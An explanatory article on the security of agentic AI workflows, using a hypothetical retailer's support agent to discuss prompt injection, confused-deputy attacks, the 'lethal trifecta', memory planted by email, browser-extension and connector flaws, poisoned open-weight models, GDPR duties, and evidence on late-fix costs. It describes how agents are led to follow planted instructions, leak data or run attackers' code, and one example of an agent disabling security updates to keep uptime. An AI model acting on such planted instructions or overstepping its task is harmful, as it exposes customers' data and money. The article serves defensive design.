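# Security of agentic workflows: why agents widen the attack surface and how to design for data security from the start

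## What an agentic workflow is and how it differs from a single application

An agentic workflow is a task that an AI model carries out in several steps across several services, such as an email account, a customer database and a payment system. An agent is the program that does this work, in which the model repeatedly chooses the next step and uses tools to carry it out until the task is finished. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that fetches a customer's record or sends an email. The security of agentic workflows concerns who can influence those steps and where the data can end up.

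In most earlier business uses of language models, a person asked a question, the model answered in text, and the person decided what to do with the answer. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS distinguishes agents from both this kind of use and traditional software. Traditional programs execute fixed instructions, and generative AI produces output that people review before they use it, whereas agents plan and carry out sequences of actions themselves, at machine speed.

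Estimates of how many companies use agents vary with the question asked. In a survey by the outsourcing and consulting company Genpact, 79% of respondents reported agents in production, but only 20% reported broad and consistent use (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Both firms sell advice on AI, and their respondents are probably more enthusiastic about it than most. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found in June 2026 that only about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI of any kind.

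### A support agent at work

Customer service is a natural place to look at agents closely. It was the most common application, at 47%, among smaller and mid-sized EU companies that use AI and automated management tools (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026).

Suppose an online retailer runs a support agent with access to five services. The agent reads tickets, looks up customer records, sends email, issues refunds through the billing system, and books phone calls through an outside company's scheduler. This set-up resembles a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

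A customer writes that the shop charged them twice for one order and asks for a refund and a phone call after five o'clock. The agent then works as follows.

1. **The goal comes in.** The new ticket starts the agent. The program around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it decides. Here that means the retailer's standing instructions (including its refund rules), a description of each tool, and the ticket.
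2. **The model picks a tool.** Its output is a piece of text in an agreed format, naming a tool and the inputs for it: look up the record for this customer number. The model cannot touch the database. The surrounding program reads the request and runs the lookup.
3. **The result comes back.** The program adds the customer's record to the end of the context. The record shows two charges of £40 against a single order.
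4. **The model decides again,** now from a longer text. It requests a £40 refund from billing. On the next pass it requests a call slot from the scheduler, and on the one after that an email telling the customer about both.
5. **The loop ends** when the model's output contains no further tool request, or when the agent reaches a limit on steps that the developer set.

The same procedure can be written as cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + rₜ, where cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the request the model produces from cₜ, rₜ is the result the tool returns, and the plus signs mean "followed by". Unless the program trims the context, everything stays in it, so it still contains the customer's own words when the model settles the refund and the customer's whole record when it drafts the email.

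Handling this ticket takes four tool calls, but other agents run much longer. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Each extra step adds text to the context, and every later decision depends on that text.

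### What the code no longer fixes

The retailer could have handled double charges without AI, using a refund page on its website. The customer types in an order number. The code finds the order, compares the charges, sends the difference to billing, and files whatever the customer wrote in the comment box. A developer wrote each of these data paths, and a reviewer can read them in the source code before release. Nothing the customer writes in the comment box affects the refund, because no code sends the comment to billing.

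The developer gives the agent tools and a goal, and the agent chooses its steps as it runs. Two customers who word the same complaint differently may trigger different tool calls in a different order. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list this among the characteristics of agentic systems, which can accomplish "underspecified objectives". The retailer is paying for this flexibility. The agent can handle a message asking for a refund, an evening call and a change of address even if nobody foresaw that combination. However, no document written in advance lists every place a customer's phone number can go. A reviewer can establish which tools the agent has and what each one accepts, but the sequence of calls depends on text that does not exist yet.

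Agentic workflows differ from conventional applications by degree, and many products with "agent" in the name are close to conventional applications. If a program uses a model only to label each ticket "billing" or "delivery", and fixed code does the rest, the model has very little control over where data goes. AWS grades systems by autonomy, from those that need a person's explicit approval before every action to those that start work by themselves in response to outside events. The support agent in its basic form is near the autonomous end, since a ticket from a stranger is enough to start it.

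### Memory, sub-agents and tool servers

A model retains nothing from one task to the next, so developers give agents a memory. The program saves notes during one task and loads them into the context of another. The support agent might note that this customer prefers calls after five and use that when the customer writes again in a month. Text from one ticket can therefore affect how the agent handles another, long after anyone has looked at the first.

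Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a job. The support agent could pass a complicated billing dispute to a sub-agent that has its own instructions, its own context and only the billing tools. The sub-agent runs its own loop and returns a short report, which the program adds to the main agent's context like any other tool result. This keeps the main context short, but the main agent typically works from the sub-agent's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

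A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The standard saves the retailer's developers from writing a separate connector for each service. The scheduling company can run a tool server, which gives the support agent a list of available tools, each described in ordinary language. Those descriptions also go into the context, so an outside company writes part of what the model reads before it decides what to do. When the agent calls a tool, the reply can also carry arbitrary instructions back to the model, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out.

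### Terms from security engineering

Most of the terms security engineers use for agents predate agents. In the examples below, the retailer is the operator, its support staff are the users, and customers are outsiders.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the support workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | All the points at which an outsider can influence a system or take data from it | The ticket form is one such point, because anyone can write in it. |
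| Trust boundary | A point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust | A phone number crosses one on its way from the retailer's records to the scheduler. |
| Untrusted content | Any text or file that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered | Every ticket, along with its attachments, falls under this heading. |
| Consequential action | An action with effects outside the agent, such as sending data, changing a record or paying money | Refunding £40 is consequential; working out that the customer is owed £40 is not. |
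| Least privilege | Giving each user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it | The agent can open the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling, and no other. |
| Access token | A digital credential that lets a program use a service within stated limits | The agent's token for the billing system permits refunds but no changes to bank details. |
| External control | A fixed rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so that the model cannot override it | The billing system rejects any refund larger than the original payment, whatever the model requests. |
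| Sprint | A short fixed period, usually one to four weeks, in which a software team builds and reviews a piece of work | In one sprint the team connects the agent to the ticket system and tries it on old tickets. |
| Design input | A requirement that a team writes down before designing a system, and against which it checks the finished system | "Card numbers never enter the agent's context" is a design input if the team agrees it before choosing any tools. |

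Two further terms, prompt injection and confused deputy, make sense only in light of how a language model handles text.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. By repeating this, it produces a sentence, a table or a request to call a tool. The retailer's refund rules, the customer's complaint, the database record and the scheduler's reply all reach the model as tokens. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* traces prompt injection to this shared format. The developer's instructions and the user's input are both strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot tell them apart by data type and has to rely on its training and the wording of the text.

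Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Early sites often built a command by pasting a visitor's input into it, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the site sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so that the database can only treat the input as a value. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that nothing equivalent exists for language models. A database engine processes commands and values differently, whereas a model processes all of its text the same way, by predicting what follows.

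Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside content the agent reads. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system to do this.

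Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by marking which parts of the context are data, or by training models to put the operator's instructions first. In David C's view, these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C predicts that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Whether or not that proves true, people designing systems today are working with models that may still follow instructions in the wrong place, even after being trained to ignore them.

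Even with better labelling, an agent would still have to decide which requests in the data to act on. The customer with the double charge asked for a call after five o'clock. Their ticket is data, but it contains a kind of instruction, and the agent should act on it. A support agent that ignored every request it found in a ticket would be useless. Whether the agent should honour a request depends on whether the person asking has the authority to ask for that particular thing, which the agent can't tell from the grammar of the sentence.

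Security engineers have long called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. Someone who lacks access to something gets a trusted program to use its own access for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who is asking.

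In an ordinary program, a developer can fix a confused deputy by making it check the requester's rights before it acts. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that no fix inside the model will be complete, and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. AWS likewise wants fixed controls outside the model to govern which tools an agent can use and what data it can reach, and it sells infrastructure for this purpose. How much those controls must cover depends on what the agent is connected to.

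## Why connecting an agent to several services widens the attack surface

Each of the retailer's five services had weaknesses before the retailer added an agent. An attacker could guess a support worker's password, or break into the scheduling company and read its bookings. The agent leaves these weaknesses in place and creates new ones by connecting the services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that every component of an agentic system, including its tools, data sources and memory, gives attackers another way in. The agent also lets each component affect the others, so the attack surface grows by more than the number of components suggests.

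### More places for outsiders to put text

Support workers used to read customers' messages themselves, and would ignore a strange instruction in a ticket or show it to a colleague. An agent that reads the same ticket may carry the instruction out. *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026) lists PDFs, email signatures and product reviews as other places where an attacker can leave such instructions.

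The support agent reads more of this text than its developers might expect. Tickets and attachments are the obvious sources, and the scheduler's replies and tool descriptions come from an outside company. Customer records are the easiest to miss because they are in the retailer's own database. A developer may well treat them as internal data, although customers typed in their own names, delivery addresses and notes for the courier. If the retailer later adds web search so the agent can look up postal delays, anyone who can publish a web page might get text into its context.

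### From four data routes to twenty

Suppose the retailer had connected its services conventionally, with four fixed integrations. The ticket system passes an order number to billing, and billing passes the refund amount to the email system. The customer database passes an email address to the email system and a phone number to the scheduler. Each of these four data routes has a fixed source, destination and set of fields.

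An agent connected to all five services can in principle move data from any of them to any of the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 directed routes. For n services the number is n(n − 1), so a sixth service, such as shared file storage, would raise it to 30.

Twenty is an upper bound on the number of routes, not a measure of risk, and the actual number depends on the tools. The support agent has read-only access to tickets and customer records. It can write to email, billing and the scheduler, but email is send-only and supplies no data. That leaves four possible sources for email and three each for billing and the scheduler, or ten routes in all. If the billing tool accepts only an order number and an amount, the three routes into billing can carry very little, and seven remain that could carry arbitrary text. Restricting the tools in this way reduces the count from twenty to seven without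 changing the model.

The count also doesn't show where the data ends up. It counts the route from customer records to email once, whether the email goes to the right customer or to a stranger, and it stops at each service, although the data may travel further. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examines the directory of connectors for Anthropic's assistant Claude, which are ready-made links to outside services. Of 487 connectors, 189 appeared to call a second AI service to fulfil a request. If the scheduling company's connector works like this, a customer's phone number could reach an AI provider that the retailer has never heard of.

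### Access pooled in one program

Many companies divide access among employees so that no one person can both issue refunds and read the whole customer database. The AI support agent needs some of both kinds of access to finish a single ticket. Anyone who gains influence over the agent can try to use all of that access at once, and so can anyone who steals its access tokens.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's powers, including the power to change contracts and approve payments. The activity logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The organisation had reviewed the agent's permissions only once, when it went live. According to RK, agents end up with such permissions because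 developers use broad credentials as the fastest way to get a demonstration working, then leave them in place in production.

Browser agents are an extreme case. A person's browser is usually logged in to their email, bank and health records, and an agent inside the browser gets the same access. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, concludes that without proper isolation, an attacker can use such an agent to compromise any data or service that the browser can reach. In August 2026 Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, presented attacks on five browser agents, from Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the Israeli news site CTech, the attacks could steal information and take over accounts without the user clicking anything.

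### Memory, other agents and speed

A successful injection lasts only as long as the task unless the agent has memory, in which case the agent may save a false note from one ticket and load it into the context of many later ones. For example, if it stores the claim that an email address belongs to the retailer's accounts department, it could send a customer's details there weeks later while handling an unrelated billing question. Deleting the original ticket would not help, because the note is now in the agent's memory and looks like something the agent learned from experience.

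Sub-agents cause a related problem, since the main agent relies on their summaries without seeing the source text. RK argues that when one agent summarises an untrusted document for a second agent with write access, an outsider in effect gains influence over the system the second agent controls. Bad information can also spread this way without an attacker. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an overloaded system starts producing false outputs, and agents further along treat them as true.

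An agent's speed increases the damage an attacker can do before anyone notices, though it doesn't give the attacker a new way in. If the support agent handles one ticket a minute and saves a false note at 6 p.m., it will have handled 900 more tickets by 9 the next morning. A person following the same bad instruction would get through far fewer and might stop to ask why. RK points to workflows with no rate limit, approval step or off switch between the model's decision and its effect.

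### The lethal trifecta

In *The Summer of Johann*, a post from August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison warns that anyone running an agent that can read both secrets and untrusted content has to be very confident that the secrets cannot get out. Two months earlier, he had coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. When an agent has all three, an attacker who can place text where the agent will read it may get the agent to fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

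None of the retailer's services has all three parts.

| Service, as the agent uses it | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system (read only) | Only the current customer's messages | Yes | No |
| Customer records (read only) | Yes | Some, in fields that customers fill in | No |
| Email (send only) | No | No | Yes |
| Billing | Yes | No | No, if refunds go only to the original card |
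| Scheduler | Very little | Yes, in replies and tool descriptions | Yes, in the booking details |

Three managers could each have good reasons to approve one of the first three services. The ticket system can't send anything, the customer database is read-only, and the email tool holds no secrets. But together they complete the trifecta. Removing the email tool wouldn't break the trifecta, because the customer records and the scheduler are enough to complete it on their own. For this reason, PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* recommends auditing a connector against what the application can already do.

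Even a single service can have all three parts. A mailbox that the agent can read and send from contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can use it to send data anywhere.

The ways data can leave the system are also hard to list in full. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, because the request itself can carry data. Restricting the agent to approved domains protects data less than it seems to if one of those domains lets the public host their own pages.

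Willison's trifecta is a test for data theft and doesn't cover every harm. A malicious ticket could cost the retailer money by getting the agent to refund an order nobody placed. This attack requires the agent to read untrusted content and have access to billing, but no private data has to leave, so an agent can pass the test and still be vulnerable.

### What five governments warn about

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five classes:

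- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, like a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets the system up, for instance by checking permissions when the agent starts and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
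- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and the outside world, through which one failure can set off others.
- Accountability risks concern finding out afterwards what an agent did and who is answerable for it.

RK observes that many teams don't record an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail to answer basic questions after an incident.

The guidance illustrates design and configuration risks with a support agent much like the retailer's. A hypothetical organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company, doesn't review the component's privileges properly, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the scheduling component. The agent still relies on permission decisions it saved earlier, so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should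 require a fresh check each time. Because the organisation has not separated its agents well, the attacker also reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds, and gains customer data and the ability to manipulate payments.

The attacker only had to compromise the scheduling component. Every later step relied on the organisation's own choices. Proper review of the component would have limited what it could reach, fresh permission checks would have blocked the account functions, and better separation would have protected billing. None of these measures requires a model to recognise an attack.

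The five governments' cyber security agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out the retailer's agent, because it reads customer records and pays out money. Many companies will decide that they want such an agent anyway, but they should know about the advice when they do.

### Four surfaces in agents that use MCP

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) draws on earlier studies of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It divides the attack surface of an agent that uses MCP into four parts and assigns 23 kinds of attack to them.

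| Surface | What it covers | Kinds of attack | In the support workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Tool descriptions, the inputs a tool accepts, and the results it returns | 7 | The scheduler's description of its booking tool |
| Transport | The connection between the agent's program and the tool server | 4 | Messages between the retailer and the scheduling company |
| Server | The tool server's own software, login checks and suppliers | 6 | The scheduling company's computers |
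| Composition | Whatever arises when several servers, tools and agents work together in one task | 6 | Customer records and the scheduler in the same context |

A company can inspect the tool interface, the transport and the server one supplier at a time, but the composition surface exists only once somebody connects the parts. Acharya and Gupta's simplest example combines a tool that reads files with a tool that sends email, which are harmless separately but can leak a file when used together.

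Another composition problem, which they call context bleed, occurs when information from one server stays in the context and the model mistakenly includes some of it in a request to another server. The support agent might add a customer's full complaint, with details of a medical purchase, to a call booking that needed only a name, a phone number and a time. The scheduling company would then receive the data without any attack.

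More tools can now also act on the outside world. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of about 177,000 MCP tools in which the share that can make changes, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also compare 12 published defences and find that none covers more than 34% of the threats on their list. That percentage counts rare and common attacks equally, so it shows how specialised the defences are but is a poor measure of how much protection each provides.

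### Four findings from July 2026

Four pieces of research on weaknesses in agents came out within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the technology news site The Next Web, presents them as four attacks with one shared flaw. All four show what can go wrong when a model has access to people's data and tools, but they result from different design choices and need different remedies.

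The security company Manifold Security studied Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's assistant work inside the browser. Another extension could trigger tasks that read the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc with its comments, and their calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), the other extension first had to be able to run code on Claude's website, so the flaw did not affect every user. Constantin faults the design because the assistant waited for a click before starting a task but never checked that the click came from a person.

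Anthropic had restricted the extension in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes ClaudeBleed as the assistant's inability to tell a user's request from a malicious program's, which makes it a confused deputy. The May change limited outside programs to a fixed set of tasks, but Manifold found that they could still start those tasks eight versions later. By default, the user had to approve the task in a dialog box. People who had switched to the mode that acts without asking did not have this protection, so Manifold raised its rating for them from high severity to critical.

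**False memories planted by email.** Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email could plant a lasting false memory in a personal assistant. An attack counted only if the assistant stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later behaved differently because of it. Attacks met all three conditions in 49 of 56 test cases with the assistant OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

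These rates are high for such a demanding definition of success. But the researchers had optimised their attacks, and the models they tested now have successors, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed against a current system. The design weakness generalises more easily. An email from a stranger could lead the assistants to write to their own long-term memory, which Zhang and colleagues assume users rarely inspect. The support agent takes notes on tickets from strangers, so it has the same weakness unless its developers restrict what it can save.

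Connectors can change after they have been approved. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* follows 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June. Of these, 931 changed, and together they gained 1,686 new tools. The connector for Slack, a workplace chat service, went from 14 tools to 32. Another 21 could only read data at the start but could create, edit or delete it by the end.

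The nine minutes in the title is an average across all the connectors, equivalent to fewer than three changes per connector over six weeks. Many of these changes were probably improvements that customers wanted, but PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors such changes, found that they rarely came with a notification or a new request for consent. A company could therefore approve a read-only connector in May and have one that sends email in June. By the end of June, 283 connectors were also adding their own instructions to the model's context. One of them told the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results. That feedback could include sensitive data the user was working on, so the instruction could open a new data route even if nobody intended harm.

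Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a security researcher secretly compromised an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of such a model. If a poisoned model runs inside an agent, it can use the agent's tools as well as mislead the person reading its answers. In a November follow-up at Microsoft, *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described how poisoned training data and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

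Sources disagree on how a buyer could detect such a model. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the code-security vendor Semgrep, argues that no current tools can reliably detect tampering in a model's weights. flyingpenguin's reply, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, argues that what matters is provenance, meaning a trustworthy record of how a model was made and evidence that nobody has altered it since. Both call for provenance records and independent checks. Until these are common, a retailer that downloads a model cannot confirm by inspection that it is safe, so it has to limit what the model could do if it were unsafe.

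### Old risks or new ones?

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. By this argument, if the retailer's support agent leaks the customer database, somebody gave it access to the whole database, which would also have been a mistake with an ordinary program or a new employee.

Trail of Bits compares attacks on browser agents to two long-standing web attacks. Cross-site scripting runs an attacker's code inside a website the visitor trusts, and cross-site request forgery makes the visitor's browser send an unintended request to a site where they are logged in. Web developers spent years building effective defences against both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes because they see AI systems as fundamentally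 IT systems, but they also say that the complexity of agents introduces new systemic risks.

RK argues that the model is rarely the weak point in an agentic workflow, and that the dangers come from capabilities chatbots lacked, such as reading live data and acting on it. But a model that was better at ignoring planted instructions would reduce prompt injection, even if it didn't end it, and a poisoned model is by definition a problem in the weights. RK therefore goes too far in saying that these problems would all persist with a better model because they are in the connections and not the weights.

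*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers, goes furthest in arguing that attacks on agents are new. Chu identifies three properties that distinguish them from attacks on a plain chatbot: harm can come from a combination of actions that were each authorised, a defence in one component can miss an attack that passes through another, and an attacker can plant an attack weeks before it takes effect. In a search that ended in April 2026, Chu also found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting from one session to the next. The memory tests by Zhang and colleagues have since begun to fill that gap.

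Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the three properties don't depend on them. The second property has a limit that matters for design, because a control in the billing system can refuse an excessive refund even if it can't detect an injection in a ticket.

A useful way to settle the argument is to ask whether the old defence still works. It does for the Claude for Chrome flaw, because the standard practice of checking where a request came from would have prevented the problem. It works partly for connectors. Companies have long known how to approve a specific version of software and review updates, but they are less used to reviewing rewritten descriptions, which can change an agent's behaviour even if the code stays the same.

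The older attack closest to planting memories in an agent is a form of cross-site scripting in which someone leaves malicious code in a comment and it runs when other people open the page. Websites stop this by making the browser treat the comment purely as text to display. This defence fails for planted memories because a language model has no equivalent setting, as David C's comparison with SQL injection showed.

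Manifold, PromptArmor and Zenity all benefit commercially if buyers believe that agents need new kinds of protection. But Chu, Acharya and Gupta, and Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, describe the same problems with memory and with combinations of tools, so vendors are unlikely to have invented them.

The retailer has to make somebody responsible for the combination of customer records and the scheduler, because none of the people who already look after billing, email and customer records covers it. If every risk were inherited, they could make the agent safe by each checking their own service.

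## The case for settling data security in the first sprint

Whoever is responsible for the combination of services also has to decide when to set its limits. Many teams leave this to a security review shortly before release. They could instead treat data security as a design input and settle it before connecting the first service.

### A requirement, a design and a check

Suppose the retailer's team writes this requirement in its first sprint: "The scheduling company receives a customer's name, phone number and call time, and nothing else." This is precise enough for a tester to prove a violation in the finished system, unlike "The agent must respect customers' privacy."

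The team then builds a booking tool that meets the requirement. The model supplies only the time, and ordinary code takes the name and phone number from the record of the customer whose ticket is open. The tool has no field for notes, so the model can't use it to pass on the customer's complaint.

Finally, the team writes two automated tests. One attempts a booking with extra text and confirms that the program refuses it, and the other inspects the message sent to the scheduling company. Both run whenever somebody changes the tool, so a developer who adds a notes field in the sixth sprint will break a test and have to justify the change.

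Suppose instead that there was no such requirement, and a security reviewer arrives two weeks before launch. The agent has been filling the booking tool's notes field with summaries of complaints, and the people who make the calls have come to rely on them. Removing the field means changing the tool, rewriting the agent's instructions and repeating the tests, and the launch date is already public. The easiest response is to add a line telling the agent to leave out sensitive details, but a planted instruction can override that line.

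A late review is still useful because agents change after the initial design. AWS advises companies to repeat their evaluations whenever models, instructions or tools change, rather than rely on a single test before release. Written requirements also help with these later reviews by giving each new reviewer something definite to check.

### Four choices that are hard to undo

The reason to start on data security in the first sprint is that later work comes to depend on a few security decisions, though nobody can settle every security question that early.

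| Decision | Tempting shortcut in a prototype | What the team has to deal with later |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the agent reads | The whole customer record | Instructions, tests and saved notes that rely on the extra fields |
| Whose identity it uses | A developer's account or a shared key | Every connection that uses the key, and logs that cannot tell the agent from the developer |
| Which services share a context | All five | The division of work between agents, and what each one passes on |
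| What the system logs | Everything, or almost nothing | Stray copies of personal data, or gaps in the history that nobody can fill |

Teams tend to get these decisions wrong in prototypes for understandable reasons. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that early deployments are "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security". Managers want to show a return on their AI spending, and developers save time by giving the agent a long-lived key. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and it usually gives the agent far more access to a service than it needs. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

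The post is informed observation based on public comments and conversations with people in the industry. It gives no figure for how many companies work this way.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say the work should start at the design stage, and observe that organisations often grant overly broad permissions at that stage. Their example of the procurement agent shows why such permissions last. Over time, other agents rely on its outputs and trust its actions, so anyone who later cuts its access risks breaking the other agents' work as well. Teams also have no reason to remove a permission if it causes no errors.

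In an April 2026 post on access controls, AWS tells developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. By that standard, the prototype can do as much damage as its permissions allow from the moment the agent reads its first real ticket.

### What data protection law requires

For personal data in the EU, settling data security early is partly a legal duty. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data protection "by design and by default", both when a company chooses its means of processing personal data and during the processing itself. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as one of those means. A company therefore has to consider the risks to people "from the outset", when it selects and configures the agent, which a team does in its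 first sprint.

The duty depends on cost, the state of the art and the nature of the processing, so it doesn't require every possible safeguard. But the AEPD expects an agent to collect only the data it strictly needs and to avoid storing information in memory by default. In its example, a customer-service agent keeps personal data from every case in one undivided memory, so customers could use prompt injection to extract information about other customers or the staff.

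The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, when processing is likely to put them at high risk. According to the AEPD, whether using an agent triggers this requirement depends on the processing and the type of agent. A company that already has an assessment should review it when it adds an agent.

Other regulators have made similar points in less detail. *Tech futures*, a January 2026 report from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, finds that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. Its examples of poor practice include agents with no clear purpose and agents connected to databases they don't need. The ICO presents these as early thoughts. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the Dutch authority warned in February that highly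 autonomous agents with broad system access can create serious security and data protection risks.

These duties cover only personal data. They would not oblige the retailer to protect itself against fraudulent refunds, so it needs a practical reason to address that risk early.

### The claim that late fixes cost a hundred times more

The usual practical reason to settle data security early is that later fixes cost more. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) puts the cost of fixing a vulnerability after deployment at 10 to 100 times the cost during coding. *Integration of Security Modules in Software Development Lifecycle Phases* (2020) attributes similar figures to research by an IBM institute: a fix during testing costs 15 times as much as one during design and twice as much as one during implementation, and a fix during maintenance costs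 seven times as much as one during testing.

These numbers closely match ratios in a well-known textbook by Roger Pressman. If a fix costs 1 unit during design, Pressman puts the cost at 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Dividing 15 by 6.5 gives about 2, and dividing 100 by 15 gives about 7.

Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about bad research in software engineering, traced the ratios in *Rubric*. Pressman's source was a set of 1981 course notes credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", and Bossavit found scant evidence that the institute existed. According to Hillel Wayne's account of the search in Computer Things' _I ****ing hate Science_ (2021), if the institute did exist, it was an internal training programme, not a research body. Bossavit nevertheless found the notes cited as a "monograph" in a 2007 book on security metrics. A 2006 article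 credited the institute with a very different figure, that a fix after release costs only four to five times as much as one during design.

A more respectable version of the claim comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who first reported the effect in 1976 using data from large projects. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, as *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) recounts. For small, non-critical systems, they put the ratio closer to five.

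*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations and found that nearly all of them led to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. It identified nine sources with evidence from real projects, most of which no longer had data that anyone could check. One report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of the cost of errors, but only one used real project data and four were fictitious examples.

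### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time, and for each defect they had recorded the phase that introduced it and the phase that removed it. The researchers estimated the time to fix a defect as

time per defect = time spent on the removal task ÷ number of defects it removed.

They then compared defects that developers had fixed soon with similar ones fixed later. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at the 99% level and more than trivial in size.

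Design mistakes took a median of 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 13 minutes in system testing. Requirements mistakes took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing, but the times varied so much that this difference could have been chance. Only the increase for planning mistakes, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in unit testing, passed both statistical tests.

This is strong evidence against a hundredfold increase as a general rule, but weaker evidence that delay adds no time. The slowest tenth of requirements fixes took at least 126 minutes each in system testing, compared with 42 in the first review. A minority of slow late fixes could matter a good deal to a company even if the typical one is quick.

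The study also has limits that affect how far it applies to agents. Its data stop before delivery, so it contains no fixes to systems in use. Earlier studies had reported huge increases even before delivery, however, so their absence here is informative. The study does not separate serious defects from minor ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. The typical project lasted two months and had six people.

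All the teams used the Team Software Process, which strongly emphasizes early reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Late fixes may have taken little effort partly because the teams had done so much work early. Menzies and colleagues mention a missile defence system of a million lines in which the cost of fixes rose only slowly, and Boehm attributed that to the developers' effort to remove architectural risks early.

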